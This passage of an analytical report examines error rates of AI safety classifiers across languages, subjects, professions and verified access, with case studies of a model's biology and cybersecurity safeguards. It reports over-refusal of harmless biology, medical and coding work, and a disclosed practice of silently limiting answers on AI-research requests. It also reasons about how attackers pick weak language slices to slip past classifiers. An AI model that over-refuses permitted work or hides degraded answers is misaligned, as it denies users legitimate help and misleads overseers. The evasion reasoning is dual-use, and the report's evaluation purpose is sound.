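The refusals also follow a pattern within MedQA. Okonkwo and colleagues report that 92.3% of the refused questions come from Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. These percentages describe the make-up of each group, but they are enough to work out the refusal rates. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 1,051, so about 205 refused and 474 answered questions come from Step 1:

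$$\text{Step 1: } \frac{205}{205+474} \approx 30\%, \qquad \text{later steps: } \frac{17}{17+577} \approx 3\%$$

A medical student revising basic science would therefore be refused about ten times as often as one preparing for the later, more clinical steps. The same calculation for the MedXpertQA image questions gives refusal rates of 29% for basic science and 4% for the rest, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one benchmark.

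On RareBench, by contrast, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 refused cases after Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt. It refused 99.7% of the largest group of cases, mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused 48.8% of another group, and most of the cases it answered there were autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these two rates to the original prompt, but the counts add up to the totals for the reworded one.) Neither the length of the symptom list nor the presence of symptoms linked to early death explained the difference. Disease category doesn't perfectly predict refusals either, since Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused a third.

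Okonkwo and colleagues question whether Anthropic's documented classifier could have caused the refusals, because none of the refused questions went to Opus 4.8 and the content did not resemble weapons research. Both observations are consistent with that classifier. They used Anthropic's API, which has no fallback by default, and Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would trigger the safeguards. Their results therefore support the smaller probe's main finding, that Fable 5 blocked many harmless biology and medicine requests before the August update.

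### Anthropic's case for blocking so much

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August, gives several reasons why Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users.

The main reason is the size of the possible harm. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful requests are also hard to recognise, because a skilled attacker can present weapons work as medical research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

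A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is part of a harmful project, $H$ the expected damage from answering it if it is, and $C$ the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Blocking is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is a million times as large as $C$, a developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Fallback strengthens the case for blocking by making $C$ smaller, because users still get an answer from a capable model.

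The safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier's boundary, and Anthropic explained in June that when the margin is wide, the requests an attacker reaches this way are probably harmless.

This reasoning works well for questions about virology but not for questions about giraffes. Explaining natural selection gives a weapons developer no meaningful help, so $H$ is tiny for that request too. Anthropic blocked such questions because it didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate them from dangerous ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the large majority who never ask about biology. The tradeoff was defensible overall, but nearly all of the burden fell on people who work or study in biology.

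### The August update

Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

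An 85% reduction for biology as a whole is therefore compatible with almost no improvement for biologists. Suppose that the classifier blocked every biology request before the update and blocks 15% afterwards, and that researchers send 10% of those requests and remain fully blocked. The block rate $r$ for everyone else is then:

$$0.10 \times 100\% + 0.90 \times r = 15\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 5.6\%$$

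The 10% is an invented figure, but any similar number leads to the same conclusion.

It is also unclear what fell by 85%. The August post applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on 1 September, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, the drop across all biology requests was probably smaller. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no FNR from before or after the change.

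Users continued to complain, and one joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day the model was released. The results give a better picture of professional use. In 10,552 runs, the model refused every long task and nearly all tasks on drug development and biosecurity. It answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark.

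Refusals depended heavily on the type of work. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily helped with statistical methods. It refused to interpret variants in the human genome, such as how they affect a patient's response to a drug. It almost always refused work on pathogens, as Anthropic intends.

The refusal rate also varied with the software around the model. On a spatial biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% in Pi, another programming tool. Outside the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands, so a test that sends only single questions would miss them. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

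### Security work and ordinary programming

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before later loosening them. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for all users. On 30 June, after the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate.

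Ordinary programmers are a different group from security professionals, and probably a much larger one. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the new classifier prevented little additional harm while producing more false positives for ordinary programmers.

In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do:

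| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

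Under these rules, an analyst who reads logs should have few problems, but a penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack their systems, can't use the model for the core of the job. A single error rate for "security professionals" would average the two groups. Anthropic also notes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques.

Anthropic reported that cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60% for Claude Code users of Fable 5.1. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allows the new version to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Allowing a type of request that the classifier used to block lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

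### Missed harm by subject

Users notice over-blocking, so the public tests of Fable 5 mostly measured that. Missed harm also varies by subject. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers on requests and conversations from eight fields. (The benchmark is separate from the multilingual PolyGuard classifiers discussed earlier.) They took safety rules from more than 150 policy documents, had language models write examples that break each rule, and then had them turn those examples into harmless ones on the same topic. These are the FNRs for four of the classifiers, calculated from the published detection rates:

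| Classifier | Messaging | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.6% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 81.0% | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.2% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 76.9% | 71.0% | 24.1% |
| WildGuard | 14.9% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 49.7% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 18.4% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 15.6% | 45.4% | 10.0% |

All four classifiers have their lowest miss rates in cybersecurity, and three of them have their highest in code. The code rules cover problems such as insecure programming patterns, which many developers never meant their classifiers to catch, so part of the gap reflects different definitions of harm.

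An older classifier, Llama Guard 2, shows why the FNR alone isn't enough to compare subjects. It misses similar shares of the harmful examples in law (13.4%) and cybersecurity (13.8%), but its F1 score is 62.2% in law and 88.0% in cybersecurity. A classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Llama Guard 2 scores lower than that in law, so it must be flagging a great many harmless legal requests.

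### Why a profession needs its own error rate

Grouping requests by subject mixes people with very different needs. Biology requests, for example, come from pupils, patients and virologists, and the August update helped pupils and patients much more than virologists.

Professionals also send more requests on the sensitive subject, so they run into the same error rate more often. If a classifier wrongly blocks each biology request with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in a session of 30 requests is:

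$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Someone who asks one biology question has a 5% chance of being blocked. A single block may end the run when a researcher has given an AI agent a long task.

A user's profession can trigger the classifier even when the request is unrelated to their work. Silicon Canals reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, got flags at the start of new Claude Code sessions, including some where the only input was "Hello". This is a second-hand account of one user. A plausible explanation is that stored memory or files from the researcher's work triggered the classifiers. A test containing only biology questions wouldn't detect these flags.

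Fallback makes a block less disruptive, but the replacement model may also refuse. In the *BioFirewall* test of toxin recognition, Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model at launch, declined to engage with 6.6% of the harmless genetic sequences. Someone who analyses sequences for a living could therefore get a refusal from both models.

AI researchers at first couldn't see when a safeguard affected them. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would limit its effectiveness on requests related to frontier language model development without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. While the limits were hidden, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell a false positive from an ordinary mistake by the model, and outside testers couldn't reliably count the safeguard's errors.

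### Verified access

Some requests are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic makes this point about penetration testing, where the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation. Developers can't tell this from the text of a request, so they have started to check users' credentials outside the conversation.

By May 2025, Anthropic was giving some users access to models without its bioweapons classifiers, after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It now runs two formal schemes. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, relaxes safeguards for professional biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models available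 through the cyber programme.

OpenAI is building a similar scheme for life scientists. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI requires a service agreement and also considers each institution's biosafety controls and intended use.

These schemes give users different error rates on purpose. In the model above, verification lowers $p$, the probability that a request is part of a harmful project, so it can be worth blocking a request from an anonymous account but answering the same request from a verified laboratory. A developer that reports one rate for both groups hides the effect of its policy. It knows which accounts it has verified, so it could easily report the two rates separately.

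Biologists who can't get verified will probably face the highest error rates. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations had access, though Anthropic planned to add others. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a foreign university may do the same harmless work as a verified user and still be subject to the public model's safeguards.

Reports should also give a separate rate of missed harm for verified users. These users can get answers that the public can't, so a stolen account or a mistaken approval could do more damage.

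### Users, people mentioned and claimed identities

Studies of bias in safeguards often conflate the user's identity (a gay man asking for help with his taxes), the people the text mentions (a heterosexual user writing about gay people) and the identity the user claims, which may be false. A classifier can be fair on one of these and unfair on another.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) mainly studied how moderation varies with the identity groups a comment mentions. It tested four commercial services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Cloud Natural Language API, and Clarifai's text moderation. Most of the material was online comments from the Jigsaw data set, labeled by the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation each comment mentions. The paper describes its question as whether services treat content from minority users unfairly, but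 these labels don't show who wrote the comments. The closest it comes to studying authorship is a set of 1,147 Reddit comments that annotators sorted into left-leaning and right-leaning.

For each attribute, Achara and Chhabra compared a majority group with everyone else: male with other genders, white with other ethnicities, heterosexual with other orientations, and physical disability with other disabilities. Their main measure, demographic parity, is the absolute difference between the shares of comments flagged in the two groups:

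$$\text{DP} = \bigl|P(\text{flagged}\mid \text{minority}) - P(\text{flagged}\mid \text{majority})\bigr|$$

For OpenAI's service, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation, and Google's Cloud Natural Language API had the smallest gaps overall.

These numbers are not differences in FPR. If a share $h$ of a group's comments is harmful, the share flagged is:

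$$h\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-h)\,\text{FPR}$$

A service can flag comments about two groups at different rates even if its error rates are the same for both. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, it flags 12.5% of the comments about a group if 10% of them are harmful, and 27.5% if 30% are harmful, a gap of 15 points. People post a lot of abuse about sexual minorities, so some of the 13.2-point gap may be correct detection. Achara and Chhabra partly address this by also comparing only comments that a language model rated as negative towards the group, but a negative comment isn't always harmful. They could have calculated the FPR for each group using the toxicity labels in the Jigsaw data.

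A classifier can have a small gap in error rates between groups and still be inaccurate. Achara and Chhabra's fairness baseline labels comments at random, so it treats all groups equally but is useless as a classifier. Google's Cloud Natural Language API came close to this baseline on fairness, but it flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services.

The gap for one attribute can change when a comment also mentions another, so an evaluation that measures attributes only one at a time can underestimate it. Among comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the ethnicity gap in OpenAI's service rose from 5.1 to 10.4 points, while the gender gap fell from 7.4 to 3.5. Among comments that mentioned gender and sexual orientation, the orientation gap rose to 17.1 points.

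Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer and Google's other service less fair, so a fairness ranking of services at one threshold may not hold at another.

Achara and Chhabra also asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the comments. The share that OpenAI's service flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the data set, and most of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe". In a manual check of 300 harmful comments, only 35 had become harmless. The services evidently respond to crude wording as well as to meaning. That could affect who gets blocked even if the text mentions no group, because people differ in how bluntly they write.

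Research on users' claimed identity is a separate literature and mostly concerns chat models' trained refusals. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short user biographies before making a request. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described a younger, female or Asian-American user. Support for a particular American football team also changed the refusal rate, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it.

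Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used the same approach with ordinary factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of them when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were the same and harmless, so the additional refusals were clearly over-blocking. However, the study tested responses to a written description, and real users with little formal education rarely introduce themselves that way. The result matters more now that chatbots store facts about their users, because a model may see such a description without the user typing it.

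Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. Okonkwo and colleagues provide newer evidence about claimed professions. In their original RareBench prompt, they told Fable 5 that it was assisting a specialist physician, and the model still refused 99.4% of the cases. When they removed the medical role and retried the refused cases, it answered 9.3% of them. Some of those answers may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and didn't repeat the original wording. Mentioning a physician clearly didn't get the questions through, and if it had, anyone could have bypassed the safeguard by typing the same sentence.

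## How to choose the slices to report

Language, script, subject, profession and account type can all change a classifier's error rates, and combining them gives far more slices than anyone could test. The choice of slices depends on what the evaluation is for and whether it measures over-blocking or missed harm.

### The purpose of the evaluation

Barocas and colleagues describe the decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation, using face recognition as their running example. Most of these decisions also arise when evaluating safety classifiers.

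The evaluator must decide whether to show that a gap exists or to explain it. Sending the same harmless questions in English and Hindi is enough to show a gap, but explaining it also means varying the script, topic and formality. The evaluator must also decide whether to study people the classifier has already affected or people it may affect in future. Traffic logs record what happened to past users, but they contain few requests from people who gave up after repeated blocks, so a forecast also needs prompts written to represent those people.

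A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and rules out other explanations, while an exploratory one looks for possible problems. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. The small pseudonymous test of Fable 5 in eight subjects was also exploratory. To confirm a gap, an evaluator might predict that a classifier blocks harmless virology questions at least twice as often in Hindi as in English, then test this on translated pairs of questions. Confirming gaps is slow, so a developer can probably do it for only a few slices and should label the rest as exploratory.

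A developer evaluating its own classifier can see the traffic, the scores and each component, while outside evaluators usually see only the final response. However, readers have more reason to trust an outsider's results, and outsiders may know about slices that the developer overlooks, such as Bangla in Latin letters.

The last decision is whether to test one component or the whole system. Barocas and colleagues warn that testing face identification only on images where another system has already detected a face hides the detector's failures. A two-stage safeguard has the same problem. Suppose the first stage passes 30% of harmful Thai requests, and the second misses 5% of those it receives. Someone who tests only the second stage reports an FNR of 5%, but the safeguard's FNR is

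$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 33.5\%$$

The rates for each slice should therefore describe the whole safeguard.

### Different slices for the two errors

Harmless users are spread over all the slices, and most can't move to another one. A biologist has to ask about biology. To see who bears the cost of over-blocking, an evaluator needs the whole distribution of FPRs, with each slice weighted by its burden:

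$$\text{burden}_k = n_k \times \text{FPR}_k \times c_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of harmless requests in slice $k$ and $c_k$ is the harm done by one mistaken block. Suppose a service receives a million harmless programming requests and blocks 0.5% of them, or 5,000. It also receives 10,000 harmless biology requests and blocks 60% of them, or 6,000. If a programmer loses one minute to each block and a biologist loses five, the totals are 5,000 minutes for programmers and 30,000 for biologists. A developer that chose slices by traffic alone might leave biology out.

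The report should also give the burden per user, because total burden can still hide a very small group, such as fifty people who can't use a product at all.

Missed harm is different because an attacker can choose the slice. On the multilingual test in *HaloGuard 1.0*, the larger model's FNR was 0.3% in English and 12.0% in the Southeast Asian group, which is probably Thai alone. Its average FNR over the test's 17 languages was about 2.5%. An attacker who knows this and has a translation tool faces the 12.0% rate, even if almost nobody else on the service writes in Thai. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each of ten attempts had an independent 12% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 3% in English. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account, but the comparison shows why the worst slice's FNR is the right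 headline figure.

An obvious objection is that getting past the classifier isn't enough, because the model must also be capable of helping in that language. The drop in Command A+'s useful answers in romanized Bangla gives this some support. Let $u_k$ be the probability that the model gives a useful answer to a harmful request that gets through. The attacker then looks for the slice with the highest value of

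$$\text{FNR}_k \times u_k$$

With these error rates, English would be as attractive to an attacker as Thai only if the model were 40 times less likely to give a useful answer in Thai (12.0 ÷ 0.3). A gap that large is possible in a language the model handles very poorly, but a modest gap wouldn't protect the slice. Even a large gap may disappear when the developer puts a better model behind the same classifier. An attacker might also get around the gap by asking in Thai for an answer in English, although a classifier that checks the answer could then catch it. The objection therefore justifies measuring $u_k$ as well, but not skipping slices where the model seems weak.

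The "worst" slice should be the one with the largest expected harm, which depends on severity as well as FNR. The slice with the highest FNR may contain only insults, while a slice with a lower FNR contains requests for help with a pathogen. A report could give the worst slice separately for each type of harm.

The argument also assumes that the person making a harmful request is looking for a weakness in the classifier. A teenager who asks about methods of self-harm probably isn't, and will write in whatever language comes naturally. For this kind of request, the FNR needs to be measured over the same full distribution of users as the FPR.

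A developer should still report both rates for every slice it selects. Otherwise, it could reduce missed harm in a small slice by lowering the threshold there, without showing that the classifier wrongly flags more honest users as a result.

### Five criteria

These considerations suggest five questions to ask about a candidate slice:

- How many people does it affect?
- How much does an error cost, either to a blocked user or to the victims of missed harm?
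- Is there a known reason to expect a gap?
- Can anyone measure the error rates?
- Could someone act on the result?

Here are rough scores for three candidates, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores are judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably change several of them.

| Criterion | Hindi in Latin letters | Professional virology | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 3 | 1 | 2 |
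| Cost of an error | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason to expect a gap | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurability | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ability to act | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 9 |

Romanized Hindi scores high on almost every criterion. It has many potential users, the Bangla results give a reason to expect high error rates, and a developer can respond by adding training data. Virology loses points mainly because there are few virologists. That matters for the FPR but shouldn't count for the FNR, since one attacker is enough to cause harm. Without the first row, romanized Hindi and virology tie at 11.

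African American English comes last largely because it is hard to measure, but that shouldn't exclude it. A developer that reported only the slices it could already measure would never learn its error rates on the others. It could pay speakers of the dialect to write test prompts, and list the slice as unmeasured until then.

A low score for ability to act is a better reason to leave a slice out. If nobody could respond to a result by changing the classifier, the policy or the fallback, it is hard to justify collecting sensitive data to get that result. But users count too, because they may be able to respond by choosing another product.

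### How slices multiply

A developer that tests seven languages and 16 policy areas has 112 combinations. If it also distinguishes three types of user, such as the public, verified professionals and programmers using the API, it has 336. With 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts for each combination, the test needs 67,200 prompts.

There are also broader slices, such as all requests in Hindi or all medical requests from verified users. Counting every slice that fixes one, two or three of these attributes gives

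$$(7+1)(16+1)(3+1) - 1 = 543$$

The extra 1 in each bracket stands for leaving that attribute open, and the final subtraction removes the pooled case.

Dividing even a large data set into fine categories quickly leaves too few examples in each to report reliable error rates. HaloGuard's written policy has 2,940 subcategories, and its data cover 46 languages, which makes 135,240 combinations. Its whole corpus, including the training data, has about 1.26 million prompts, an average of only about nine per combination.

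A practical plan is to report every slice defined by one attribute, then add the combinations of attributes that score highest on the five criteria. It can miss combinations that nobody suspected.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A classifier can look fair on every attribute separately and still be very unfair to people with a particular combination of two attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects all black men and all white women, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, it selects half of each race and half of each gender, so a check of either attribute alone finds nothing wrong.

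The same can happen with language and subject. These are invented FPRs for a safety classifier, with equal numbers of harmless requests in each of the four combinations:

| | Programming | Medicine | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Hindi | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Both languages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A report by language would give an error rate of 5% for both English and Hindi, and a report by subject would give 5% for both programming and medicine. Neither would show that the rate for Hindi speakers with medical questions is 9%.

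Such exact cancellation is probably rare. A more likely cause is dilution, where the affected combination is a small part of both larger slices. Suppose a classifier blocks 60% of 200 harmless medical questions in Hindi and 1% of everything else. If there are 10,000 harmless Hindi requests in total and 10,000 harmless medical questions in English, the FPR is about 2.2% for both Hindi and medicine, which looks only slightly high.

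Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

Their proposed standard covers a large family of subgroups at once. For each subgroup $g$, it requires

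$$P(\text{in } g \text{ and harmless}) \times \bigl|\text{FPR}_g - \text{FPR}\bigr| \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance. The first factor gives small groups less weight, because estimates for them are unreliable. It can also excuse a severe failure. Suppose the service in the dilution example has 110,000 harmless requests in total and almost no harmful ones. Hindi medical questions are then about 0.18% of requests, and their FPR is about 59 percentage points above the overall rate. The product is about 0.1%, so a classifier that blocks most of these questions would satisfy a tolerance of 0.5%. For missed harm, weighting by size would be even less suitable, since it discounts the small slices that an attacker might choose.

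Checking every subgroup is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can do it in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. Their proof also suggests a practical method, in which an auditor takes the harmless requests and trains a simple model to predict, from group attributes alone, which ones the classifier blocked. If the attributes help predict the blocks, they point to a group with an unusual FPR. This method won't always find the worst group, but ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are intractable in theory.

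The auditor must restrict in advance which attributes can define a slice. Otherwise, the auditor could define a group as everyone the classifier got wrong, and reach the true but useless conclusion that any imperfect classifier is unfair to that group.

### Automated slice discovery

Researchers have built tools that automatically search for slices where a classifier performs poorly. The early tools need a labelled test set, the classifier's predictions and a table of each example's attributes, such as language, subject and account type.

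Slice Finder, described by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, starts with slices defined by one attribute and compares the classifier's average loss (a measure of its errors) inside and outside each slice. It keeps a slice if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size is large enough:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\text{loss}_S - \text{loss}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}}$$

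The denominator contains the variances of the losses, so an effect size of 1 means that the two groups' average losses differ by about one standard deviation. If too few slices qualify, Slice Finder adds a second attribute to those that didn't, then a third. It outputs a short list of problem slices, starting with those that have the fewest attributes. For example, a model that predicted income from census data had an average loss of 0.35 overall and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

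Slice Finder doesn't search for smaller slices within one it has already reported. This keeps the list readable, but it could hide the worst failures. For example, if it reported "biology" for Fable 5, it wouldn't go on to check pupils and virologists separately.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise this rule and rank all slices by a score instead:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\text{error rate in slice}}{\text{overall error rate}} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\text{total examples}}{\text{examples in slice}} - 1\right)$$

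The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. SliceLine finds the exact top slices without testing every combination of attributes. Adding an attribute cannot increase the number of examples or errors in a slice, so the tool can calculate the best score any narrower slice could reach and discard whole branches of the search.

The setting of $\alpha$ matters a lot for safety classifiers. In the earlier invented service, biology makes up 3% of harmless sessions and the classifier blocks all of them, compared with 3.97% of harmless sessions overall. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced, biology scores −4.1. SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores, so it would leave biology out. No slice can have a positive score at that setting, because it would have to contain more than 100% of the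 errors. With $\alpha = 0.95$, biology scores 21.4.

By default, SliceLine also ignores slices smaller than 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This limit is sensible for finding over-blocking in a large data set, but a search for missed harm may need a lower limit or a test set with extra examples from rare slices.

Both tools work only if somebody has recorded the right attributes. If nobody has recorded the script of each prompt, for example, neither tool can show that romanized text is the problem. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter.

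*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for weak slices without needing recorded attributes. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then groups inputs that are similar and have similar errors, and finds a short description for each group. In tests on images and medical recordings, covering 1,235 settings with known weak slices, it found 36% of them. This was better than earlier methods, but it means that when such a tool finds no weak slices, that is only weak evidence that the classifier has none.

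### Discovery with language models

Newer tools use language models to suggest categories. In *EvalTree* (2025), a model describes the ability each test question requires. The tool groups these descriptions into a tree, then scores the system under test at every branch. For a safety classifier, the tree might divide biology into pathogens and anatomy, and pathogens into vaccine production and disease history. *GH-ESD* (2025), which concerns image recognition, has a language model propose failure patterns and then tests them statistically.

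A tool that sorts an existing test set can only find failures that the set contains, a limit that *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out for earlier methods. If the set has no Swahili prompts, the tool can't find errors on Swahili.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new tests. It alternates between looking for unfamiliar topics and writing variations on questions that the model got wrong. It groups the failures by the kind of mistake, then compares some of them with similar questions that the model got right, to find where the problem stops. However, it relies on questions whose answers software can verify. Whether a chemistry request breaks a safety policy is often a matter of judgement, so a version for safety classifiers would probably need expert labels.

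*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to safety classification. An algorithm chose which Jigsaw comments an annotator should check for membership of a slice. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", 250 labels out of 12,504 were enough to identify membership with 85.8% accuracy. Slices about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because such comments share obvious words. People had already defined all these slices, so the study shows that an evaluator can find more members of a suspected slice with few labels, which is easier than discovering a slice that nobody suspected.

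### Confirmation on fresh data

A discovery tool searches for errors, so the examples it returns make the error rate look higher than it is. Suppose a classifier blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless questions about vaccines and allows the other 98%. A tool might collect those 20 into one group, and a person who reads them would conclude that the classifier generally blocks vaccine questions.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detection model did badly. Then they collected images that matched each description and checked the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

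| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another discovery tool | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All 136 descriptions tested | 51% |

Domino clearly helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on it were still wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they matched at least 15 of the 20 images (60%, against 61% for all the descriptions based on the two tools). The three students who saw each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. If a separate model explains the failures instead, *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that its explanation may not reflect how the tested model works.

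These results concern images, and people may describe groups of prompts more accurately. But text has the same selection problem, and it is worse when a tool generates its own tests. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the tests generated from MMLU questions. The tool steered its tests towards failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users encounter them.

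The remedy is to treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis to test. The evaluator writes down a definition of the suspected slice, collects new prompts that fit it without looking at the classifier's verdicts, and measures both error rates. The new prompts should include kinds that the definition covers but the original examples didn't. Testing on new prompts also guards against slices that look bad by chance, which become more common as a tool searches more slices.

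### Who decides, and the privacy of group data

Developers usually choose the slices in their own reports. They have an interest in leaving out embarrassing ones, and they may not know where to look for errors. Virologists, Bangla speakers and penetration testers know which requests they need to make, so developers should ask such users to nominate slices before running the test. Outside evaluators can add others. To find slices where the classifier misses harm, developers also need people who think like attackers, because users have little reason to notice harmful requests that get through.

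Some slices require information about the user, and collecting it can cause harm. Barocas and colleagues point out that a data set recording group membership can endanger the people in it, and that some people may not want an evaluation, even one meant to help them. A log that links users' sexual orientation to their conversations would be dangerous in a country that criminalises homosexuality. The same log may also record that a safety classifier flagged someone for bioweapons or terrorism, and if that flag was a false positive, a leak could harm an innocent person.

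Guessing users' group membership avoids having to ask them, but Barocas and colleagues object that guesses can be wrong and can impose labels that people would reject. They suggest that evaluators can sometimes use observable properties instead, such as skin tone rather than race. For a safety classifier, the observable properties are the language, script, subject and wording of a request. These properties usually affect the classifier's output more than the user's identity does, and a developer can measure them without profiling anyone. However, a result for one style of writing doesn't directly show how the classifier treats an ethnic group, whose members write in many styles.

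When the user's identity does matter, paid volunteers are often the best source. They can say how they speak or what they do for a living, consent to the test, and write prompts that never enter the traffic logs. This costs much more than reusing existing data, and Barocas and colleagues note that it may put an extra burden on already disadvantaged groups. For professions, a developer can use records from its verification scheme, but it should tell verified users that it will compare their error rates.

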